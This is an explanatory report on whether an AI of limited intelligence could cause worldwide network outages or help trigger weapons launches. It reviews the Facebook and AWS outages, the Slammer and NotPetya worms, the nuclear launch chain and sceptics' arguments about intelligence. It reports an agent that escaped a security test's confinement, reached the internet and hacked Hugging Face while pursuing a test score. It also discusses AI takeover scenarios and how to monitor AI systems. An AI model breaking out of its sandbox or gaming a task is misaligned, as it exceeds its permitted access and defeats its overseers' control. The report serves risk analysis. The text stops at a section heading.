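# Whether an AI of limited intelligence could still break the internet or launch weapons

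## What breaking the internet or launching weapons would involve

Much of the argument about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than people at almost every mental task. Some writers doubt that any system could have the powers this argument assumes. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that even unlimited cognitive ability would not bring unlimited skill in the world, because chaotic systems such as the weather cannot be predicted far ahead. Curtis Yarvin, in Gray Mirror's *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, goes further and concludes that AI poses no risk at all. Even if these writers are right about the limits of intelligence, an AI that cannot foresee next year's politics or talk a stranger into anything it likes might still disable computer networks or help to set off weapons.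 Sceptics about superintelligence therefore also have reason to ask whether such an AI could do severe harm in these ways.

Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that the leading AI companies have no idea how to build a superintelligence, but still expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if they continue as they are. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, had already argued that AI can pose important policy problems without being superintelligent, but used the examples of disinformation and inequality, which are different kinds of problems from an attack on a power grid.

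Intelligence here means the ability to find patterns and choose actions that achieve a goal. It is separate from access, such as a password, a network connection or physical control of a switch, and from resources, such as money and computing power. The distinction matters because some harms require very little intelligence but a great deal of access.

### How the internet holds together

The internet is made up of many networks. Internet providers, universities and companies such as Facebook each run their own, and no central office keeps a map of how they all connect. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass this on. If a network stops announcing its addresses, nobody outside can find a path to its machines, even if they are working normally.

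The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the names people type into the numerical addresses machines use. A user's device sends a query to a server called a resolver, which either returns a recent answer it has stored or fetches a new one from the domain owner's name servers.

Facebook's disappearance in October 2021 shows how the two systems depend on each other. *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by Martinho and Strickx of Cloudflare, which runs a large public resolver, describes the outage from the outside. A configuration change had disrupted Facebook's whole internal network, and no attacker was involved. At about 15:40 UTC, Facebook's routers began withdrawing routes, including those to its own name servers. Some other Facebook addresses remained reachable, but this didn't help users because resolvers could no longer translate the name into an address. WhatsApp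 and Instagram went down as well. Apps and users kept retrying, so resolvers around the world had to handle thirty times the usual number of queries. The name became available again at about 21:20, some five and a half hours later.

A second weakness is dependence on a few suppliers. Many organisations rent their computers from a cloud provider, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the largest. In October 2025 a fault in one AWS region, in Northern Virginia, lasted 14 hours. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, the messaging service Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had trouble, and thousands of websites and apps went down worldwide. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that some owners of internet-connected mattresses lost sleep. Amazon's analysis, which InfoQ (2025) summarises, traces the fault to a "race condition", a flaw that causes errors only when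 automatic processes happen to act in a particular order. The flaw was in the software that manages DNS entries for DynamoDB, an Amazon database service. Programs could no longer look up DynamoDB's address, so other Amazon services that relied on the database also failed, including the one that starts new virtual servers.

Online services also depend on companies other than Amazon. BCS, the British professional body for computing, describes a fault at the content delivery company Akamai that took down two gaming platforms and the online services of Lloyds, HSBC and Barclays. Software suppliers create the same kind of dependence, because millions of machines running one program share its flaws and receive the same updates.

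"Breaking the internet" can mean causing outages that differ widely in extent and duration. A local outage cuts off a town, a company or perhaps a country. A worldwide outage lasting hours disrupts services used everywhere until engineers undo the fault. A lasting loss would leave large parts of the network out of use for weeks or longer. A bad setting probably wouldn't be enough to cause this. It would probably take wiped data on a vast number of machines, ruined equipment, or an attacker who keeps breaking what engineers repair.

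The Facebook and Amazon failures were worldwide outages that lasted hours, and causing them took no intelligence. They are much weaker evidence about a lasting outage, because the machines were intact and nothing was interfering with the repairs. Even so, Facebook's staff had difficulty restoring service.

### Flaws, worms and gaps

Deliberate attacks on computers usually start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software or equipment that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. Exploits can be hard to develop, and many known flaws never yield a reliable one. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could repair it, so no update protects against it yet.

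A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, so one exploit can reach machines in every country. Yarvin grants that vulnerable servers must exist but adds that "infinite intelligence won't be infinitely better at finding them". That may well be true, but a worm needs only one or two good exploits, and a finite intelligence might be good enough to find those.

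The simplest defence is an air gap, the separation of a computer from every outside network. It removes the easy way in, but an attack can still arrive on the memory sticks and laptops that people carry across.

### From a warning to a launch

A nuclear launch in response to an attack runs through five links: sensor, assessment, decision, order and crew. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025) describes the American chain. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine almost at once, and ground radars can pick up the missile roughly ten minutes after launch. Officers at the commands responsible for aerospace warning and for nuclear forces then assess whether the attack is real. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that they use two sources that work by different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, so that a fault in one kind of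 instrument should not be mistaken for an attack. Senior officials and advisers confer with the president, who alone decides. Another Congressional Research Service paper puts the flight time of a missile from Russia at around 30 minutes, and cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and choose. A code on a card confirms the president's identity, the Pentagon's command centre turns the decision into a short encrypted order, and the launch crews check that order against codes from a locked safe before they act.

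An AI could do harm in this chain without sending an order. It could corrupt what the sensors report or mislead the officers who interpret them, and people further along the chain would then act on the false information. American policy is to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. That rules out handing the decision to a machine, but it doesn't prevent an officer in the loop from being deceived by convincing evidence of an attack that isn't happening. Older equipment has provided some protection so far because it had no connection to the internet, but Knight-Boyle expects its modern replacements to be more exposed to cyberattack.

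Other weapons require fewer human decisions before they fire. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision, so a mistaken assessment can lead to a shot that no president or crew approved.

### What agents can do, and how an AI could be the cause

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. It runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command. In late 2026, millions of software developers use agents daily with minimal issues, according to Newport, a critic of the companies that make them. Agents write programs, test them and operate other software, often for long stretches without supervision, and an operator can run many of them at once. The same skills can be used to break into computers. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that in July 2026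 an agent running on some of OpenAI's most advanced models got out of the closed environment of a security test, reached the internet and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent can therefore already break into a company's systems without anyone having chosen that company as the target.

An AI could be the cause of a disaster in three ways.

- **People use it to attack.** They supply the aim, and the AI supplies skill or labour that they lack.
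- **It errs in a job it was given.** Amazon's DNS software did roughly this in 2025, and it was ordinary automation. An AI agent with the same permissions could make the same sort of mistake, or a stranger one.
- **It acts against its operators**, doing what they have forbidden or slipping out of their control.

The remedy depends on the cause. A developer can guard against misuse by screening customers and training the model to refuse harmful requests. The people who deploy an agent can guard against error by testing it and limiting what it is allowed to access. An AI that acts against its operators has to be confined and monitored in ways that still work when it tries to get round them.

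The Hugging Face break-in is hard to classify as either error or disobedience. OpenAI's agent broke in while pursuing a high score on a hacking test. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the security researcher Alan Woodward as saying, "It's not gone rogue"; in his view, the agent did what it was asked to do, and cheated. That seems right about the aim, which came from OpenAI, but less convincing about the means, since the agent broke out of the confinement OpenAI had set up. The episode is relevant to limited AI because a goal, some skill and weak confinement were enough to produce it, even if the agent had no ambitions of its own.

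### What counts as serious

"Severe harm" needs a number, and a law offers one. The State of California's *SB 53* (2025) regulates the developers of frontier models, which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes in a single incident:

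- more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or
- property damage or property losses above $1 billion.

The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The statute's preamble lists both malicious uses and malfunctions as sources of catastrophic risk, a division similar to the one above, and includes loss of control among its examples.

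This report uses the law's thresholds but not the rest of its definition. The law exempts lawful activity of the federal government, for instance, which would probably exclude an honest error by an AI inside the American military. Here, "serious" means more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, or more than $1 billion of property damaged or lost, in one incident, whoever was responsible.

Outages are hard to judge by this measure. SB 53 counts intangible property, so destroyed data should qualify, but it does not mention lost business. A day without card payments might cost shops and banks well over a billion dollars and, on a strict reading, damage no property. Estimates of an outage's cost usually include lost business, so an estimate above $1 billion does not show whether the outage passed the Californian threshold.

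SB 53's threshold of 51 deaths or injuries is also far below human extinction, which would mean the deaths of more than eight billion people. Newport contrasts "cyber mayhem" with "catastrophic risk", using the second phrase to mean something near the end of humanity, but a good deal of mayhem would be catastrophic by California's definition. Evidence that a limited AI could black out a region and kill several hundred people would not prove that it could kill everyone. Most of these harms are modest in scale, except those from nuclear weapons. A single wrong launch could lead to a war that kills millions, though even that would not by itself amount to extinction.

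### Four questions for every case

Past accidents and attacks, laboratory tests, and war games all provide evidence about whether a limited AI could do serious harm. They are hard to compare directly, but four questions make it easier.

1. **How much intelligence did the harm take?** Facebook's outage took none. Finding a new zero-day in well-kept software has usually taken an expert.
2. **What else did it take?** The usual candidates are access, speed, the number of copies at work and physical reach, meaning the ability to move or break things outside a computer. A brilliant attacker without access may achieve less than a careless employee with it.
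3. **What stopped it?** It may have been a repair, a person who distrusted the screen, the attackers' own restraint, or plain luck. A safeguard that worked by design deserves more trust than one that happened to work once.
4. **What would a current AI change?** It might stand in for scarce experts, or act before the defenders can. It might equally add nothing that the attackers did not already have, and defenders can use it too.

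## Arguments that intelligence has limits, and the replies

Writers who doubt the power of superintelligence point to two kinds of limits. Some are limits in principle, things no intelligence could do because the outcome is chaotic or the information is missing. Others are limits in practice, things that today's AI systems do badly but later ones may do well. Either kind matters to an attack on a network or a weapon only if it takes away an ability the attacker needs.

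### Chaos

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace thought that an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object could see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson use chaos theory to argue against this. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially with time, and since no instrument is perfectly precise, a forecast works for a while and then becomes worthless. After about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather less accurately than a guess based on the local historical climate.

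On the website of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Heninger applies the idea to a simplified pinball table. Three disks stand in a triangle, and a ball bounces between them without friction. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm. Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart.

1. They hit the curved edge at slightly different points, where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The angle between those directions is at least d/R.
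2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the bounce doubles the difference. The two paths now spread apart at an angle of at least 2d/R.
3. The balls travel at least the distance L before they meet another disk. By then the gap between them is at least 2Ld/R.

With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the gap by at least five, and N bounces multiply it by at least 5^N. If d starts at 10^-10 m, about the width of an atom, twelve bounces enlarge it about 244 million times, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball expected to hit the centre could miss the disk entirely.

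Measuring the ball's position to the width of an atom instead of a tenth of a millimetre is a millionfold improvement in precision, but it extends the prediction by fewer than nine bounces. Beyond that, quantum mechanics sets a limit that no amount of thinking can overcome, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

Chaos rules out plans that depend on a long chain of exact consequences. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of an AI that says something to its keeper, which alters the keeper's tone of voice with the next person. This leads to a series of events that no human could follow, until the AI has factories that can kill everyone. The AI would have to predict something unpredictable at some point in such a chain.

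Chaos doesn't show that an AI would stay near the human level. If chaos is common and planning requires prediction, people shouldn't be able to plan either, but they can. To show that chaos limits AI this much, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, and nobody has shown that. People can also manage chaotic settings without predicting them. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that return it, which keeps it away from the chaotic parts of the table. Similarly, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but vibrating it fast enough will hold it upright.

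Unlike pinball tables, computers are designed to be as predictable as engineers can make them. The hardware corrects small electrical errors before they can grow, and a program given the same input will usually do the same thing again, except when a flaw depends on timing, like the one behind Amazon's outage in 2025. An exploit that works on one machine will therefore usually work on others with the same software. The attacker cannot foresee the aftermath, such as how far a worm will travel or how a government will respond. That would frustrate an AI that wanted a particular political result, but it would matter much less to one that only wanted damage or did damage by mistake.

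### Missing information

Yarvin objects that the world contains only so many useful patterns. José Luis Ricón quotes the 2021 version of this argument in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail*, a long essay on the risks of AI. Yarvin gives a cat an IQ of 14, a person 140 and a superintelligence 14,000. The person understands addition much better than the cat does, but the superintelligence understands it hardly any better than the person does. Yarvin argues that the simplest patterns are the most useful, and that people have already found most of those.

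In his 2022 essay for Gray Mirror, Yarvin adds the problem of ignorance, using an example from the physicist Richard Feynman. Someone asks an AI how long the Emperor of China's nose is, but nobody has seen it because the emperor always wears a mask. A very clever AI might study his DNA and portraits of his relatives, and might make a better guess than any human. But the emperor's doctor could measure the nose with calipers and would be more accurate every time.

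Yarvin bases his doubts about how well an AI could find vulnerable servers on this comparison. AI systems that look for flaws in software have since tested those doubts, but the comparison is weak in any case. An outsider has no information that determines the length of the nose, whereas a flaw in a program follows from its code, and anyone can read the code of much of the software that runs the internet. If the code is secret, an attacker can often send the program a request and see what comes back, so an AI could take measurements too.

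The Log4Shell flaw, for example, sat for years in publicly available code before it came to light in 2021. Ricón notes that it left many systems open to anyone who sent them a simple GET request, the message a browser sends to load a page. Finding it required no new information, only someone to look in the right place, and an AI that can read a lot of code quickly might do that.

In Gray Mirror's *Do not punch rationalists*, Yarvin proposed that anyone who wanted an AI to learn from the internet could restrict it to GET requests, which in theory change nothing on the server. He had never heard of a GET request being enough to take over a server. Readers sent him real cases, and in his next essay he conceded that he had put it slightly too strongly. A larger problem is that he assumed nobody would let a program they can't understand do more than read, whereas software developers now let agents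 run commands on their computers every day.

Reasoning alone cannot reveal some information, such as the layout of a power station's private network or the codes in a launch crew's safe. An attacker has to break in and look, or find someone who knows, so more intelligence is a poor substitute for access.

### Persuasion

Yarvin argues that the listener limits what an AI can talk people into. A superintelligence trying to manipulate a system administrator can use only messages that the administrator can understand and won't dismiss as strange. Chaos may limit persuasion too. AI Impacts points out that neurons can behave chaotically, typically becoming unpredictable in under a second. If this affects the brain as a whole, an AI could not copy somebody's brain and rehearse a conversation on it until it found the words that work. Heninger and Johnson regard the effect of this chaos on human behaviour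 as partly unsolved.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They give little weight to experiments that seem to show otherwise, because the subjects had so little to lose by giving in. In one set of tests, some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others stood to lose at most something like a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

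Yarvin argues that if an AI could take over the world, it should certainly be able to take over a high school. He imagines an unpopular first-year student with an obedient superintelligence who wants to become homecoming king and control the curriculum and the staff. Yarvin finds the idea absurd, and it may well be. But the same student might have little trouble shutting down the school's network for a week, since that wouldn't depend on his being popular.

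Ricón accepts that persuasion has a low ceiling. He thinks no orator could have convinced Germany between the wars that only paperclips mattered. But he replies that the skill of a good human con artist is enough for many purposes. This seems right for break-ins. An attacker who writes to ten thousand employees only needs to know that a few will open the attachment, not which ones, and averages can often be predicted even in chaotic systems. The ceiling protects more when the attacker needs one particular person to do something that person has strong reasons to refuse, such as launching a missile.

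### Physical tests

Yarvin also argues that nobody can design an advanced machine by thought alone. Physicists know the laws that govern water, he writes, but cannot calculate its boiling point to within 10 per cent, and rocket engineers still need test stands. An AI trying to invent a killer robot would therefore need a site to build and test prototypes, and could not just work out the design in secret and order the parts. He rejects AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, as a counterexample because he thinks it learned the tricks evolution uses and cannot simulate atoms in general.

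Ricón calls this reasonable but not airtight. He hopes that AI will automate much of engineering, but he too doubts that anyone could build good robots without trial and error and experts on site. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within a few hours. Self-driving cars went through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

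This is probably the best argument against the idea that an AI could invent a new weapon overnight. It is weaker when the AI uses existing weapons and networks, which other people have already tested. Software is also unusually easy to test. An attacker can install the program it plans to attack on a private computer and try an exploit thousands of times without anybody noticing. Industrial equipment is harder to test, and an attack like Stuxnet, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, may require a physical test rig.

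### Long horizons

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that unpredictability affects which kinds of work AI will excel at. They call a goal short-term if others can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design, a piece of software or a won game of chess. A long-term goal, such as maximising a country's output over a generation, requires a strategy that nobody can confidently assess before it is carried out. As the horizon lengthens, every forecaster's error grows until it levels off at that of a simple rule of thumb, so the large advantage a cleverer forecaster has at short horizons almost disappears.

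They argue against the scenario in which humanity loses control to an AI with long-term goals of its own. They accept that such an AI may exist, but doubt that it would have an overwhelming advantage over people who have short-term AI systems to help them. They compare the contest to one between a firm with an AI chief executive and a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

As evidence they use scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations, which other researchers had matched to men's later careers.

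| Occupation | Horizon, in Barak and Edelman's view | Average cognitive score |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | shorter | 7.4 |
| Economists | shorter | 7.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | shorter | 6.8 |
| Political scientists | shorter | 6.8 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | longer | 6.7 |
| Parliamentarians | longer | 6.4 |
| Mayors | longer | 6.2 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | longer | 6.2 |
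| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | longer | 5.8 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if raw intelligence were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top thousandth of the population, around three standard deviations above average. On intelligence tests, chief executives of large firms score about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man. Doctors score higher, at about 1.2, but the chief executives earn three times as much.

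The data only weakly support so large a claim. AI Impacts suggests a simpler explanation, that chief executives also need other qualities, such as charisma, and that firms accept somewhat less intelligence to get them. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7. Barak and Edelman count the number of people involved as part of the horizon, so under their theory one might expect scores to fall instead. Differences of one standard deviation between Swedish men are also weak evidence about a system far outside the human range. AI Impacts accepts that intelligence helps less when the future is chaotic, but says the argument doesn't show that the benefit is close to zero.

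Barak and Edelman also make an argument about training. Developers often train an AI by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it succeeds. If each step carries some chance of a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 10 per cent risk at each step, about 35 per cent of attempts get through ten steps, but only about 3 in 100,000 get through a hundred. Strategies that take years to succeed are therefore very hard to learn by trial and error. Many tasks on a computer are much easier to learn, because each command returns a result at once and the AI can start again from the same point.

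Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass current human performance at hacking within a few decades. They group hacking with software development and engineering, as tasks where intelligence helps most. Their argument against an AI takeover is therefore also a reason to expect AI to be good at breaking into computers. They are hopeful about defence too, because the same abilities could help people write far more software that is mathematically proven to be secure.

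### Problems that are hard to compute

Some tasks are short and easy to check but may still be beyond any intelligence. Computer scientists use NP for the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P for those it can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Whether P equals NP is the most famous open question in the field. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone with the data could check a proposed group, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group.

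Encryption depends on problems of this kind, because a key is easy to check and hard to find. Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that if someone proved P equals NP and gave an efficient algorithm, people's first reaction would be that it would "kill cryptography". He believes P does not equal NP and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". His co-blogger Bill Gasarch replied that if P did equal NP, civilisation would have to get through a period of broken encryption before it saw any benefits.

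In October 2026 AI overturned a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is like a row of n switches with a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The question is whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so n switches have 2^n. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that for some constant c greater than zero, every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps. Better methods might need fewer steps, but the number would always grow exponentially with n.

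OpenAI's AI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the proof gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent proportional to n log log n/√(log n). This exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so no constant c can satisfy the hypothesis. The proof also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis.

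In practice, the new algorithm doesn't help anyone read encrypted messages, even though cryptography problems can be turned into puzzles of this form. 许 (2026), in the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, lists cryptography among the fields where this is possible, along with chip design and scheduling. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm simply tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and rules. That number has more than 39,000 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80, so the algorithm tries every setting on any puzzle that fits into a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat the methods people already use for such puzzles.

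The result also does not carry over to other hard problems. Fortnow notes that translating the travelling salesman problem, for example, into 3-SAT adds so many switches that the gain disappears. Common encryption methods rely on separate assumptions. RSA assumes that factoring very large numbers is hard. Mathematicians have known for decades how to factor in less than exponential time, and the people who choose key lengths already allow for that.

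It is harder to say how long the barrier will hold. OpenAI's models solved fewer than a tenth of the open problems the company gave them, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), and Fortnow saw nothing in the results that brought P versus NP closer to being solved. But he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs like these within five years, so his forecast that the barrier will last a lifetime deserves some caution. Even a proof that P equals NP might yield an algorithm too slow to use.

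For now, good encryption probably does stop a very intelligent attacker from finding a key by calculation. Attackers usually get around it by stealing a password or using a flaw in the software at either end. Finding such a flaw is also a search in which each candidate is quick to check, and in the worst case it may be as hard as finding a key. Fortnow points out that even if P and NP differ, existing tools could work well on the problems people care about, and real software is not designed to make its flaws as hard as possible to find.

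### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate puts too much weight on intelligence. They argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary engineering could keep an AI from gaining power even as it becomes more capable. For instance, the principle of least privilege gives a program only the access its task requires, and a circuit breaker automatically halts a system that passes a safe threshold. Financial regulators tightened circuit-breaker rules after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

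Those who argue that intelligence has limits are right that it doesn't automatically bring power. Ricón agrees, remarking that an AI in a small data centre in the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest. An AI becomes dangerous in a society where strangers can rent computers and people deal with one another online.

On a network, however, capability can quickly become power, because a skilled attacker can use an exploit to gain access that nobody granted. Owners also grant access freely when it saves them work, as Amazon did with the software behind its 2025 outage. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a misbehaving agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, but they treat this mainly as a reason to prevent such a concentration of control.

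Narayanan and Kapoor say that people's slowness does not matter in most areas, and that where it does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and leave people in overall charge. This is less reassuring for network defense, which may be another area where speed matters, because the attacker chooses the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and dynamics that need a deeper treatment.

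### What is left without the science fiction

Ricón's essay is the most direct attempt to assess how dangerous an AI would still be if the sceptics were right about its limits. He assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that the AI cannot improve itself much, and that it persuades no better than the best human con artist. The AI still has its speed, memory and skill at planning. He asks the reader to imagine all of Google's employees able to share thoughts, remember whatever they like and think a hundred times faster. He concludes that an AI equivalent to that could threaten humanity's existence, given enough time.

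Ricón also assumes that every safety measure has failed and that somebody has given the AI the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable. The hundredfold speed is another of his assumptions. He considers what such a system could do, but not how likely anyone is to build one.

Speed seems the most solid of the three advantages. Ricón mentions the 2017 theft of personal data on 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax, which the company took more than two months to notice. In two months, an AI working at a hundred times human speed could do more than sixteen years of human work. Memory also helps, because an AI going through a shop's stolen customer records might recognise the name of someone in the nuclear chain of command, which an ordinary thief would probably miss.

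Planning is more doubtful because of the arguments from chaos and long horizons, which Ricón largely accepts. He expects big social processes to be about as predictable to an AI as to a very clever person with good software, and he doesn't believe that any plan could reliably start a civil war in Brazil. He thinks surprising strategies are more likely where a computer can simulate the outcome or the rules are strict, as in games and program code. He cites Pegasus, spyware that took over phones through an old image format that hardly anyone had considered dangerous.

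Ricón sees obstacles for the AI that have nothing to do with intelligence. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needed about 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has, so an AI of that size could not spread like a computer worm and would have to run in large data centres, which are fairly secure. Reviewers of the essay objected that compression might shrink the models and that an AI could spread its work over many machines. Ricón also expects attackers to get into air-gapped systems only as they do now, by deceiving the people who work with them. Criminals and governments already attack the internet constantly, and he isn't sure how much worse an AI would make it, especially if defenders use AI to find and repair flaws first.

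Most of a computer attack consists of short steps. The attacker looks for a flaw, tries to exploit it and learns within seconds whether it worked, and a failed attempt often does the attacker no harm. Limits on forecasting hardly hinder this kind of work. Tricking a government into launching a missile, however, depends on how a few people will interpret an alarm under great pressure, and an attacker can neither rehearse it nor count on a second try. Limits on prediction and persuasion therefore offer real protection against a deliberate plot to trigger a launch, but none against an AI that raises a false alarm by mistake.

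## Worms and faulty updates that disabled networks worldwide

Programs that could neither plan nor learn have already disrupted networks around the world. Some were used in attacks and others caused accidents, but all of them followed fixed rules that people had written beforehand. An AI would not need to be superintelligent to do as much damage, so it matters why the damage was only temporary.

### Slammer

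On 25 January 2003, slightly before 05:30 UTC, a worm called Slammer began spreading among computers that ran Microsoft's SQL Server, a database program. The worm was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that it infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and believe the true number was higher.

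The worm's author didn't have to discover the flaw it exploited, because the security researcher David Litchfield had found it in July 2002. Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public. The author also made mistakes in the random-number generator that picked the worm's targets, so each copy would try only part of the internet. The worm still spread everywhere because different copies tried different parts.

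Slammer spread quickly because it fitted into a single packet of data and didn't need a reply, so an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. Early on, each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 copies a second. Code Red, a worm from 2001, was slower because it opened a connection to each possible victim and waited for an answer.

In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimate that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, give or take a second. Code Red had needed about 37 minutes to double. If Slammer had started from one machine and kept up its early pace, the arithmetic would be:

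- Going from 1 machine to 75,000 takes log₂(75,000) ≈ 16.2 doublings.
- At 8.5 seconds each, 16.2 doublings take about 138 seconds, or 2.3 minutes.

On the same assumptions, the worm would have infected only about 130 machines after one minute but nearly 18,000 after two. Someone who noticed it at the end of the first minute would have had little more than another minute to stop it.

Real growth was slower, partly because the worm was running out of vulnerable machines to infect. If a is the share of vulnerable machines already infected and the worm picks its targets at random, a grows at a rate proportional to a(1 − a). While a is small, nearly every vulnerable machine the worm finds is uninfected, but by the time a reaches 0.9, only one in ten is.

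The worm also ran out of network capacity. At 4,000 packets a second each, 75,000 copies would have sent 300 million packets a second. The actual total levelled off at a little over 55 million after about three minutes, because the copies were competing for the same connections and some networks had failed under the load.

The Slammer worm did its damage through the traffic it generated, as it carried no instructions to destroy anything. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines stopped working, and emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals. Most of the trouble started inside the affected organisations, where one or two infected machines could fill the whole internet connection.

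Within an hour, engineers at many sites were blocking the worm's packets, which were easy to recognise and used a channel that few people needed for anything important. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that system administrators cannot respond to threats this fast and that defences have to be automatic.

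They also thought a similar worm could have been far worse. It might have carried a destructive program or used a flaw in more popular software. If it had travelled over the channel that carries web pages or DNS queries, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm. It could also have stopped spreading after ten minutes and remained unnoticed on 75,000 machines.

An AI could hardly have made Slammer spread much faster, because network capacity already limited the worm's speed. An AI would add more by finding a flaw that nobody had patched, or by deciding what to do with the infected machines.

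### NotPetya and Maersk

NotPetya, which struck in June 2017, was built to destroy data. It looked like ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, but its encryption could not be reversed. According to CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis* (2025), a case study from an American programme on the security of industrial equipment, NotPetya hit computers in at least 65 countries and did an estimated $10 billion of damage.

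The attackers got in through a software supplier by tampering with an update to MEDoc, a tax-accounting program. Customers who downloaded the update from 22 June onwards installed the malware with it. The American and British governments blamed Russia in February 2018, as Meyer reported in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* (2018). Columbia University's *NotPetya* (2022) describes the attack as a Russian operation directed at Ukraine and associated businesses, and follows what happened to Maersk, a Danish shipping company caught up in it.

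The attack disabled the systems Maersk used to take bookings, open the gates at its terminals and record what was in each container, though the company never lost control of its ships. BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* reports that three days after the attack, Maersk was still working to extend gate services at several ports. Staff did much of the work by hand in the meantime. Maersk's chair later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days. Maersk put the cost at $250–300 million.

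Besides reinstalling its machines, Maersk needed to recover its records of which users and computers belonged to its network. Companies keep these records on servers called domain controllers. According to one journalist, Maersk recovered the data from a domain controller in Ghana that happened to be disconnected when NotPetya struck, though BTW Media cautions that this is not an official forensic finding. If the account is true, Maersk's recovery depended partly on luck, since nobody had unplugged that server as a precaution. The Columbia study recommends dividing a network into segments, so that malware in one part cannot easily reach the rest, and having a robust plan for recovering data.

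NotPetya probably passes California's $1 billion threshold. Some of its $10 billion in damage must be lost business, which the law may not count, but the attack also permanently destroyed data in dozens of countries. It took more skill than Slammer, and governments attribute it to a state. But the attackers did not need to predict where the malware would spread, and the damage to a Danish shipping line may well have been incidental.

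### The CrowdStrike update

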